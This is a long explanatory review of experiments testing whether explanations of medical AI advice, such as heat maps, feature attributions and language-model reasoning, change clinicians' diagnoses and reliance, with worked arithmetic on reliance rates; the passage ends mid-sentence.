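# Do explanations of AI tools change the decisions of clinicians and regulators?

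## What counts as an explanation, and when has it changed a decision?

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to give people reasons for the outputs of AI models. Most current models are neural networks, which compute an answer through millions or billions of numerical steps that nobody can follow by reading them. In medicine, where AI tools analyze scans and suggest diagnoses, researchers and policymakers have often proposed explanations as a safeguard, on the reasoning that a doctor who can see why the software gave its answer can judge whether to accept it. Experiments can test this by comparing the decisions people make when they see only the AI's answer with those they make when they also see an explanation.

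In an invented case, an emergency doctor looks at a breathless patient's chest X-ray and attributes a shadow at the base of the right lung to heart failure. The AI software diagnoses pneumonia and marks the same shadow in red on a heat map laid over the X-ray. The doctor hesitates, then changes the diagnosis to pneumonia.

An explanation, broadly defined, is anything that appears with an AI output to say why the model gave it, so the red patch counts. The patch changed the decision only if the doctor would have kept to heart failure after seeing the word "pneumonia" alone. An experiment that compares doctors who have the AI and its heat maps with doctors who have no AI cannot show whether the heat maps changed decisions, because the AI's diagnosis alone may account for any difference. A changed decision is also not necessarily a better one, since the doctor might have switched just as readily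 if the software had been wrong.

### The kinds of explanation

The heat map is a form of feature attribution, which scores how much each input, or each region of an image, contributed to the output. *PulmoX-Net* (2026), which describes a model that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, uses a common technique, Grad-CAM. The software calculates how strongly the score for the predicted category depends on activity in the network's last convolutional layer, a late stage that still keeps a rough map of the image. It then stretches that map over the X-ray and colours the most influential areas red. The colours show roughly where those areas are but do not trace the outline of a lesion. Clinicians reviewed 100 of these heat maps and found full or partial overlap with the expected abnormality in 95%. However, all 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the review does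 not show how the maps look when the model is wrong, which is when a doctor most needs them.

A heat map shows which pixels influenced the network, but not what the network detected there. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor who recognises a kidney in the highlighted region but cannot tell whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. They defend explanations overall, and point out that this problem is smaller for health records, where each input has a plain meaning. If the method highlights a patient's glucose and body mass index, a clinician can at least ask whether those are sensible grounds. With images, a heat map is better for exposing a wrong focus than for confirming a right one. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*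 (2023) reports that such maps showed many models for detecting covid-19 on chest X-rays had used features outside the lungs, including the marker for a portable X-ray machine, which is generally used for sicker patients.

Software can also justify a diagnosis by showing similar cases. Our doctor might see a typical pneumonia X-ray from the training data next to the patient's own, but would have to work out in what respect the two images are alike. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) groups explanations into feature-based, example-based and textual ones. It suggests that physicians might benefit most from a contrastive explanation, which identifies the most influential features and the values that would have led to a different result. For the patient in the emergency department, the explanation might be that the model would have diagnosed heart failure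 if the patient's temperature had been normal.

Written explanations give reasons in ordinary language, and language models now usually write them. A related format is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before or with its answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) showed radiologists several such formats, including step-by-step reasoning and a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of candidate diseases that doctors use. According to the trade report *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, the format changed how radiologists used the advice. Such text reads like a colleague's reasoning, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that drove the diagnosis. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the output, and persuasive if it makes people more likely to accept the output, whether or not it is faithful.

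Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure generates them for an existing model, and that procedure can itself go wrong. A small decision tree or a points-based risk score doesn't need one, because a reader can follow the whole calculation. Mechanistic explanations aim for something comparable in large networks by describing the internal computation that produced an output. One method is to find which parts of the network carry out which task. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a few active features that people can try to label. For the X-ray, a mechanistic explanation would trace the steps from pixels to "pneumonia", which is far more than a red patch shows.

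### Two meanings of "mechanistic"

In medicine, a mechanistic account of a drug describes what the drug does in the body. Cinà and colleagues use the word in this sense when they discuss drugs that doctors prescribe although nobody has a mechanistic explanation of why they work, but they also describe mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to dissect a model. Here, "biomedical mechanism" always means the causal process in the patient's body, and "mechanistic explanation" always means an explanation of the computation inside the model.

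A mechanistic explanation can be faithful to the model and contain no biology of the disease. For example, a researcher could trace every step by which a covid-19 model reads the portable-machine marker and raises its estimate of risk. A heat map may also fall on a feature whose biology doctors understand well, while the model's use of it remains unknown. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra electrical pathway in the heart produces a slurred upstroke, the delta wave, on the electrocardiogram. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (2026) warns that a highlight on that segment shows a statistical association and does not prove that the algorithm reasons from cardiac physiology.

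A cardiologist who sees the highlight will naturally supply a physiological explanation for it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) calls this risk an "illusion of interpretability," in which clinicians infer mechanistic insight from a heat map that provides none, especially when the map matches their intuition. The doctor in the emergency department knows how pneumonia clouds a lung and may assume the software uses the same knowledge.

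### Which decision?

An explanation might affect whether a doctor follows the software on one patient, whether a hospital adopts it, whether a regulator authorises it for sale, or whether it is later withdrawn. These decisions require different knowledge. The doctor needs to know whether the software is right about this X-ray. The hospital needs to know how often the software will be right on the hospital's own patients and whether staff work better with it, and a red patch on one image is little help with either.

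Explanations might still matter for larger decisions, such as whether a model goes to trial. Cinà and colleagues argue that developers could discard a clinically implausible model before it reaches a trial, and that doctors who check individual explanations could spot a fault that recurs across patients, but they don't measure how often either happens. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) observed that a substantial proportion of the AI-based devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved used black-box models such as deep networks, so the FDA evidently did not generally require a model to be interpretable before it could be sold.

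Experiments have mostly studied decisions about single cases, because researchers can collect many of them in an afternoon and check each against a known answer. The measures that follow apply only to these decisions.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a person says or feels about the AI's reliability, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is how far the person's decisions follow the AI's advice, which researchers measure by watching what people do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank client who may distrust an adviser and still conclude that taking the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general and reject one recommendation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time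 or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

Questionnaires predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their reliance on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendation, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Participants who used the AI's explanations tended to report more reliance, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less.

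Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, studied a situation close to our emergency-department scene. They recruited 12 British radiographers whose job includes writing diagnoses, and showed each of them 18 examinations of arms, hands and shoulders. The radiographers gave their own reading first, then saw a heat map, then the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal. After each kind of feedback, they rated their trust and said whether it would change their mind. The better the heat map or verdict matched a radiographer's own reading, the higher the trust rating. Yet only two responses, or 0.7%, indicated a change of mind after the heat map and verdict together. Trust ratings alone would therefore have shown mostly who agreed with the AI, and almost nothing about whether it changed their decisions. The study cannot show whether more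 changes of mind would have been good, because it used the radiographers' own majority view as the correct answer for each image.

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, is only one possible cause of overreliance. A junior doctor who has never seen the disease may instead follow a wrong suggestion because they have no contrary judgement to override.

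### Two rates instead of one

To tell overreliance from underreliance, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for a decision, show the advice, and ask again. They set aside every case in which the person's first answer matched the AI's, because a doctor who says pneumonia, hears pneumonia and repeats pneumonia has given no sign of relying on anything. Two rates describe the remaining disagreements:

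- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Somebody with perfect judgement would have a RAIR and an RSR of 100%. Somebody who always follows the AI's advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and somebody who never follows it has the reverse.

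The two-step design doesn't match many workplaces, where the advice arrives together with the case. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that asking for a first answer may also anchor people to it. The design has still become the norm. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 used the two-step design.

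### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, so that exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in a share *a* of the cases. The clinician cannot tell good advice from bad, and follows the AI in a share *f* of cases regardless of merit. The clinician then ends up right in two ways, by following the AI when it is right and by ignoring it when it is wrong:

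accuracy = *fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)

Suppose the AI is right in 80 of the 100. With no explanation, the clinician follows it 60% of the time, accepting 48 of the 80 pieces of right advice and resisting 8 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice. Accuracy is 56%. Now suppose a heat map raises *f* to 75%, only by making the clinician more likely to agree with the AI. The clinician accepts 60 of the 80 and resists 5 of the 20, and accuracy rises to 65%. A trial that reported only accuracy would show a gain of nine percentage points. But RSR has dropped from 40% to 25%. The clinician's judgement is no better, and they now follow 15 pieces of wrong advice instead of 12.

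Compare this with an explanation that really does help the clinician spot bad advice, leaving RAIR at 60% and lifting RSR to 85%. The clinician gets 48 cases right by following and 17 by resisting, which again makes 65%. The two explanations look identical until the AI gets worse:

| Invented condition | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy if AI is right in 80 of 100 | In 50 of 100 | In 30 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
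| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 56% | 50% | 46% |
| Explanation that only raises agreement | 75% | 25% | 65% | 50% | 40% |
| Explanation that exposes wrong advice | 60% | 85% | 65% | 72.5% | 77.5% |

If the AI is right in half of the cases where it disagrees with clinicians, getting them to agree with it more often does not change their overall accuracy, because it adds as many errors as it corrects. If the AI is right in fewer than half of those cases, more agreement makes them less accurate.

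*a* is above a half, meaning the AI is right in most disagreements, exactly when the AI is more accurate overall than the unaided clinician on the same cases. This is because cases where both are right or both are wrong cancel out. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the clinician 80%, with independent errors. In 1,000 patients they disagree on 260, and the AI is right in 180 of those, or 69%. If the hospital next door has different scanners and the AI's accuracy there falls to 70%, while the clinician's stays at 80%, they disagree on 380 patients and the AI is right in only 140, or 37%. An explanation that makes doctors more compliant would help in the first hospital but hurt in the second, and no one could have predicted the harm from the first hospital's accuracy figures alone.

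Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same formula for all the advice a person receives, assuming an AI that is right more than half the time. They conclude that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong can never, on average, beat the AI working alone. They also construct two interventions for a person who blindly follows half the advice of an AI that is 70% accurate. Both raise the person's accuracy from 50% to 60%. One lowers the share of advice followed to 30%, all of it right, but the person still rejects some right advice. The other raises the share to 90%, and all the advice the person rejects is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI and separately measures the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

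### The same arithmetic in real data

Schemmer and colleagues measured their two rates in 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict. The other half also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted to show the strength and direction of their influence. The AI was right on 86% of such reviews, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. RAIR was 30% without highlighting and 39% with it. RSR was 72% without highlighting and 69% with it, a difference well within chance.

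Without highlighting, participants switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of cases when it was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. The researchers took the 72% of cases in which participants rejected wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it to a high degree, but it looks more like stubbornness. With highlighting, the switching rates were 39% and 31%, a small gain in discrimination. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.05 for the rise in RAIR), but the gain appears real. The AI was no more accurate than the participants, so agreeing with it more often could not by itself have raised their accuracy. Yet seeing the advice raised accuracy by about 2.5 points in the highlighted group and lowered it by 1.6 in the other.

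Other experiments look more like the agreeable clinician. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, and a lower RSR than no explanation. The confidence intervals are wide, and the one for the loss in RSR runs from about 1 to 25 points. The direction still fits the familiar trade-off, in which people accept more of the AI's bad advice along with more of its good advice.

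A summary figure can easily mislead about whether explanations improve judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance, the share of trials in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the results are split by whether the AI was right, there is no sign that people judged its advice better. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, and explanations pushed people towards following the AI with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell the two apart.

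Most medical studies report overall performance without separating cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review from 2026, found 13 studies that compared performance with explainable and unexplained AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Explanations may sharpen judgement in some settings, or they may push people towards the AI's advice in every setting, which would help or harm performance depending on how often the AI was right. Only results split by whether the advice was correct can distinguish between these possibilities. The better-measured experiments can't simply substitute for medical ones, because 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people.

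## Do explanations change what clinicians decide?

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared AI advice with and without an explanation in an experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor read written cases of 16 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Doctors disagree widely about how much of each these patients need. For some patients, the participants saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the doses an AI system recommended, or the AI's doses with an explanation that listed the measurements that had most influenced them (a simple feature attribution).

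The AI's advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without it. With the list added, the average shift was 85 ml an hour. The average shift in vasopressor dose was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the list. The advice therefore changed prescriptions, but the explanation had no visible effect on the size of the change. Colleagues' doses had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. The study did not measure whether the AI improved prescriptions, because sepsis dosing has no agreed right answer and the researchers counted shifts in either direction.

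Nagendran and colleagues suggest two reasons why the list may have added nothing. Doctors may already have been following the recommendation as much as they were ever going to, or, tired from making one decision after another, they may have settled early into a habit of using or ignoring the list. Several participants also said that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. This is a problem for feature attribution, because part of the appeal of AI is that it can find patterns doctors don't see, and an accurate list of those patterns will look wrong to the doctors who have to act on it.

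An average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2025 Oxford study by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar judged the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. They judged 65 images alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between rounds. The explanation highlighted parts of training images that resembled parts of the new image. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation, though the second drop is well within what chance could produce.

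Six of the ten participants did better with the explanations and four did worse. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so agreeing with it was the easiest way to improve. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% once the explanations appeared, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. That participant told the researchers that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

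Some of this spread would have appeared even if the explanations had no effect, since people rarely give the same estimate twice. But the participants who rated the explanations as helpful tended to be the ones who improved, and noise alone would not often produce that pattern. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study had only ten participants and tested many characteristics for correlations. Age, experience and prior opinion of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have identified these users in advance.

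### Marks that show where to look

A mark on a scan can help a doctor by pointing to an abnormality the doctor has missed, which a list of measurements can't do. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice. Some of the X-rays also had an annotation marking where the condition was visible. Emergency and internal medicine physicians were 5.66% more accurate with the annotation. Radiologists were 3.41% more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

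The paper's title emphasizes the non-specialists, but the contrast between the groups is weaker than it looks. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not show that the groups differ, and 5.66 and 3.41 are not far apart. On the hardest X-ray, the annotation seemed to help radiologists considerably too. Perhaps the benefit depends on whether the individual doctor would have missed that abnormality, which happens to specialists less often.

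All the advice in the experiment was correct, so the experiment did not test whether participants would reject an annotation that marked the wrong place. The researchers also told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that the same advice came from a radiologist. The AI label was associated with gains of 4.22% for non-specialists and 3.15% for radiologists. These were almost as large as the gains from the annotation, but neither gain from the label was statistically significant.

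A larger trial by some of the same researchers did include wrong advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Everyone read every scan without AI, with the AI's verdict, and with the verdict plus annotations on the scan, in three separate sessions in random order. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), which summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that 50 participants were radiologists, 75 were less experienced readers, and the AI was right on 80% of the scans.

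The main finding was that underreliance did more harm than overreliance. Readers tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain. Annotations reduced this underreliance, particularly on difficult scans that contained a bleed. This would make sense if annotations help by showing readers where the bleed is, since the software presumably has nothing to mark on a scan without one.

The mix of scans may partly explain the main finding. The AI was right on 40 scans and wrong on ten, so readers had four times as many chances to reject right advice as to follow wrong advice. A reader who rejected 10% of the right advice and followed 30% of the wrong advice would make four errors of underreliance and three of overreliance, even though wrong advice was three times as likely to lead to a mistake. The finding is still useful to a hospital whose AI is right four times in five, but it does not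 mean that clinicians are better at spotting bad advice than at recognising good advice.

It is harder to tell how much the explanation itself contributes. Yesil gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy, meaning that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 84% higher with correct, annotated AI advice than with no AI. This comparison does not separate the effect of the annotation from that of the advice, and it leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong.

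Other work suggests that clinicians often do ignore good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, from knee scans to electrocardiograms. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and ignoring good advice was a more common and more damaging mistake than following bad advice. If that holds in practice, even an explanation that only makes clinicians agree with the AI more often could help where the AI is more accurate than they are.

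### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

Some doctors in the sepsis experiment found the list of measurements implausible, so an explanation built from familiar clinical criteria might do better. Dermatologists distinguish melanoma from harmless moles by established visual characteristics. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues trained a classifier to detect those characteristics, name them in text and mark the regions where it found them. Adding these explanations to the AI's advice raised dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Their accuracy also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

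The group then ran a second experiment, this time recording where dermatologists looked (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*). Each of the 76 dermatologists viewed 16 magnified images of lesions, half of them melanomas. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas caught and the share of harmless moles cleared, was 79.9% with plain advice and 82.7% with explanations. The 2.8-point gain was significant this time (p = 0.013), but it amounts to less than half an image out of 16 per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 scored the same.

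All the dermatologists saw the same images twice, first with the plain advice and then with the explained advice, so any benefit of a second look counted in favour of the explanations. Chanda and colleagues reply that, according to studies in radiology, doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. This addresses the concern that participants remembered individual lesions, but it is less relevant to the possibility that they had become more practised or were paying more attention. The researchers accept that differences in diligence between the phases could have affected the result. The brain-scan trial avoided this problem by randomising the order.

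It is also unclear why accuracy improved significantly in 2025 but not in 2024. The later classifier was more accurate on its test images (86.5% against 81%). Participants in 2025 also had fewer questions to answer alongside each diagnosis, and they saw only the explanation in which the classifier was most confident, whereas the earlier participants saw all of them. The researchers think that showing all the explanations may have been confusing. That is plausible, but all three things changed at once, so their effects can't be separated.

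The eye tracking shows that dermatologists paid some attention to the explanations. When they agreed with the classifier, they made 14.2 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per image with plain advice and 16.7 with explained advice. When they disagreed, the figures were 19.6 and 22.7. Some of the increase must come from having more on the screen to look at. The effect on decisions was much smaller. Of 753 diagnoses in the eye-tracking data, dermatologists agreed with the classifier on 644 in the plain phase and 658 in the explained phase, a net change of 14.

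In an imaging experiment that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, clinicians performed best when they saw the model's prediction without an explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

### Written reasoning

The most favourable result for explanations among clinicians comes from an experiment with written explanations from a language model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five candidate diagnoses with a short justification for each,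 or step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought).

Radiologists who saw the AI's chain of thought scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. They scored 7.2 points higher than those who received a diagnosis and little else (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Radiologists who saw the ranked list scored lowest of the three AI groups, at 2.5 points above those without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

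The 7.2-point difference comes from comparing 23 radiologists with 24 others, so a few unusually good diagnosticians in one group could account for much of it. The researchers therefore adjusted for the radiologists' experience, expertise, computer skills and similar characteristics. The estimate fell only slightly, to 7.0 points, but the confidence interval now included zero (−0.9 to 14.9, p = 0.081). These adjusted numbers are a little uncertain, because the paper reports the same estimate and interval for a comparison with the unaided group, and one of the two entries is probably an error.

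The chain-of-thought group also received slightly more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and on 15 when it did not, since asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer as well as its presentation. The paper reports how often radiologists' final diagnoses matched the model's. The ranges in this table include both cases where the accompanying reasoning was sound and cases where it was faulty.

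| Format of the advice | Cases the model got right, of 20 | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no reasoning | 15 | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Chain of thought | 16 | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis only) | 13 | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, most of the gain came from cases where GPT-4's advice was right, and some of it came from GPT-4 getting one more case right in the chain-of-thought group. That group received right advice on 16 cases and followed at least 90.8% of it, which gave each radiologist an average of at least 14.5 correct answers on those cases. The group shown little or no reasoning received right advice on 15 cases and followed at most 90.1% of it, which gave an average of at most 13.5 correct answers. That difference of one case in 20 accounts for at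 least five of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of advice quality in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and reasoning were correct, the chain of thought still did better (p = 0.016). But when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant advantage. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 95.8% with the ranked list, which had looked like the worst format overall. The researchers fairly object that this filter excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. It also leaves fewer cases and less room to improve, so the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that the format made no difference.

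Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the model's chain of thought as when they saw only its diagnosis. This makes it harder to defend the researchers' proposal that step-by-step reasoning lets physicians check the model's logic, follow it when it is sound and override it when it is flawed. The chain of thought looks protective only when compared with the ranked list of five diagnoses, where radiologists accepted most of the wrong first choices. The researchers suspect that a list of five gives an illusion of completeness and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility.

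The quality of the reasoning made little difference either. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the chain of thought was correct and 94.0% if it contained errors. If they had been checking the logic closely, they should have followed it more often when the reasoning was correct. A simpler account is that seeing a page of reasoning made radiologists slightly more willing to accept the diagnosis, which improved their accuracy because the diagnosis was usually right. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in the study, so almost anything that increased agreement with it would have raised their scores.

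The bare diagnosis sometimes came with a brief rationale, so the comparison was not quite between an explanation and none. The chain of thought was also longer, averaging 189 words against 63. An experiment that gave every group identical diagnoses and varied only the text around them would avoid most of these problems.

### From a good rating to a tool in use

Explanations might also persuade clinicians to adopt a tool in the first place. In their 2024 experiment with 116 clinicians, Chanda and colleagues took dermatologists' higher trust and confidence as a sign of willingness to adopt systems that come with explanations. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* cites the experiment as support for future use in patient care, and describes explainability as something both physicians and patients demand.

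Participants in the Oxford ultrasound study were less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice after working with the model and its explanations. Their average agreement that they would be comfortable doing so fell from 4.30 out of 5 before the study to 3.50 afterward. The explanations may not have caused the drop, because participants had also seen the model's estimates without explanations by then, but they evidently did not make participants more comfortable overall. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00 after participants saw the explanations, a change too small to distinguish from chance in ten people.

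The intensive-care doctors were even less enthusiastic. On a five-point scale, trainees rated their likelihood of using an AI system for sepsis prescriptions at 2.55, and senior doctors rated theirs at 2.16. They rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 and 1.97 respectively. When asked what evidence would matter for their use of such a system, the doctors rated randomised trials at 3.33 and observational studies at 3.01. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but these doctors seem to have cared more about proof that the system works than about reasons for a particular dose. One participant in the ultrasound study similarly said that proven accuracy was "as much explanation as I need".

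Clinicians' ratings of an explanation are also an unreliable guide to its effect. In the sepsis experiment, doctors who called the explanations useful did not prescribe any closer to the AI's doses than doctors who called them useless. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists rated the three formats as similarly helpful, although their scores differed. The ultrasound study is the exception, since opinions of the explanations tracked changes in accuracy. These results are compatible, because following advice more closely and getting better answers are different outcomes. Still, a hospital that chose between two displays by staff preference could easily buy the wrong one.

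Explanations added little time in these experiments. Intensive-care doctors took 79 seconds per case with plain AI advice and 83 with the explanation, and the ultrasound participants took 17.2 and 19.6 seconds per image. Both differences could be due to chance. Explanations did not clearly save time either. In the brain-scan trial, readers with correct, annotated advice were 1.81 seconds faster per scan than readers without AI, but the confidence interval included zero. Yesil interprets this to mean that checking the annotations took up whatever time the advice had saved. A manufacturer could therefore hope to market annotations as improving accuracy, but would struggle to market them as saving time.

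### Test cases and patients

All of these results come from vignette studies or similar experiments, in which clinicians judged scans or written cases and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. The most important difference from ordinary practice is the mix of cases. In the 2025 melanoma experiment, half of the lesions were melanomas, and a doctor had found every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy. Most lesions in an ordinary clinic are plainly harmless.

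How often an alarm is right depends on how common melanoma is among the lesions examined. Suppose a classifier catches 86.5% of melanomas and clears 86.5% of harmless moles. Among 1,000 lesions of which 500 are melanomas, it raises about 433 correct alarms and 68 false ones, so an alarm is right in 86% of cases. If only 20 of the 1,000 are melanomas, it raises about 17 correct alarms and 132 false ones, and an alarm is right in 12% of cases. A dermatologist in that second setting should usually disagree when the software reports melanoma, even if the marked region and the list of characteristics look convincing. The experiment cannot show whether dermatologists would do so, because its participants saw images in which an alarm was normally worth following.

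Vignette studies also don't capture how doctors adjust treatment over time. Participants prescribe once and move on to the next case, but as Nagendran and colleagues point out, a doctor who gives a patient with sepsis more fluid can watch the blood pressure and revise the dose an hour later. Over months of use, clinicians might learn which kinds of patient the software gets wrong. Explanations might speed up that learning, or clinicians might stop reading them. Nicolson and colleagues recorded only the first reactions of people who had never used heat maps to analyse an image before.

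Other differences could change the results in either direction. The dermatologists had no patient history and could not ask anyone how a mole had changed, so they may have relied on the classifier more than they would in a clinic. Yesil mentions interruptions, fatigue and legal liability, any of which could make both kinds of mistake more common. A tired doctor may accept advice without reading the reasons, and a doctor worried about a lawsuit may follow the software against their own judgement or refuse to rely on it at all.

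In a later experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded what 19 intensive-care physicians prescribed in a hospital's simulation suite before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. This was closer to working on a ward than answering an on-screen questionnaire, but it still involved no real patients. Studies in real clinics do not necessarily examine decisions. The multicentre melanoma study, for example, collected its cases during patient care and compared the software's accuracy with that of dermatologists, but did not examine whether the software changed how they managed their patients. A hospital that already uses such a tool could test whether explanations change decisions by switching them on for a random half of its clinicians and comparing biopsies, treatments and missed diagnoses between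 the two groups over the following year.

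## Do explanations help clinicians notice that the AI is wrong?

Explanations such as heat maps or written reasons protect patients if they make clinicians more likely to reject the AI's wrong advice. But doctors accept a good deal of wrong advice even when it comes with no explanation, and an explanation would have to overcome that tendency.

### Wrong advice without an explanation

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 emergency and internal medicine physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two, on randomly chosen X-rays, were wrong. Radiologists did 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that an AI had written them. Radiologists rated the advice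 labelled as AI lower in quality, but the label did not significantly affect their accuracy.

Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% rejected the wrong advice both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% rejected the advice both times. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who were wrong twice "susceptible", but two cases are too few to sort doctors into types. By these figures, radiologists who received wrong advice gave a wrong diagnosis about half the time. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error on each case, 25% would be wrong twice and 25% would be right twice, close to the observed 28% for each. None of the personal characteristics measured predicted who was susceptible.

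Physicians in that experiment felt less confident when they relied on wrong advice, which gave them some warning. But *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study of general practitioners who diagnosed skin lesions, found that wrong AI advice cut correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7.

Doctors might still discover the errors by seeing what happens to their patients over time. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. The researchers said that an AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had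 recovered. The AI's labels were worthless, because recovery did not depend on them.

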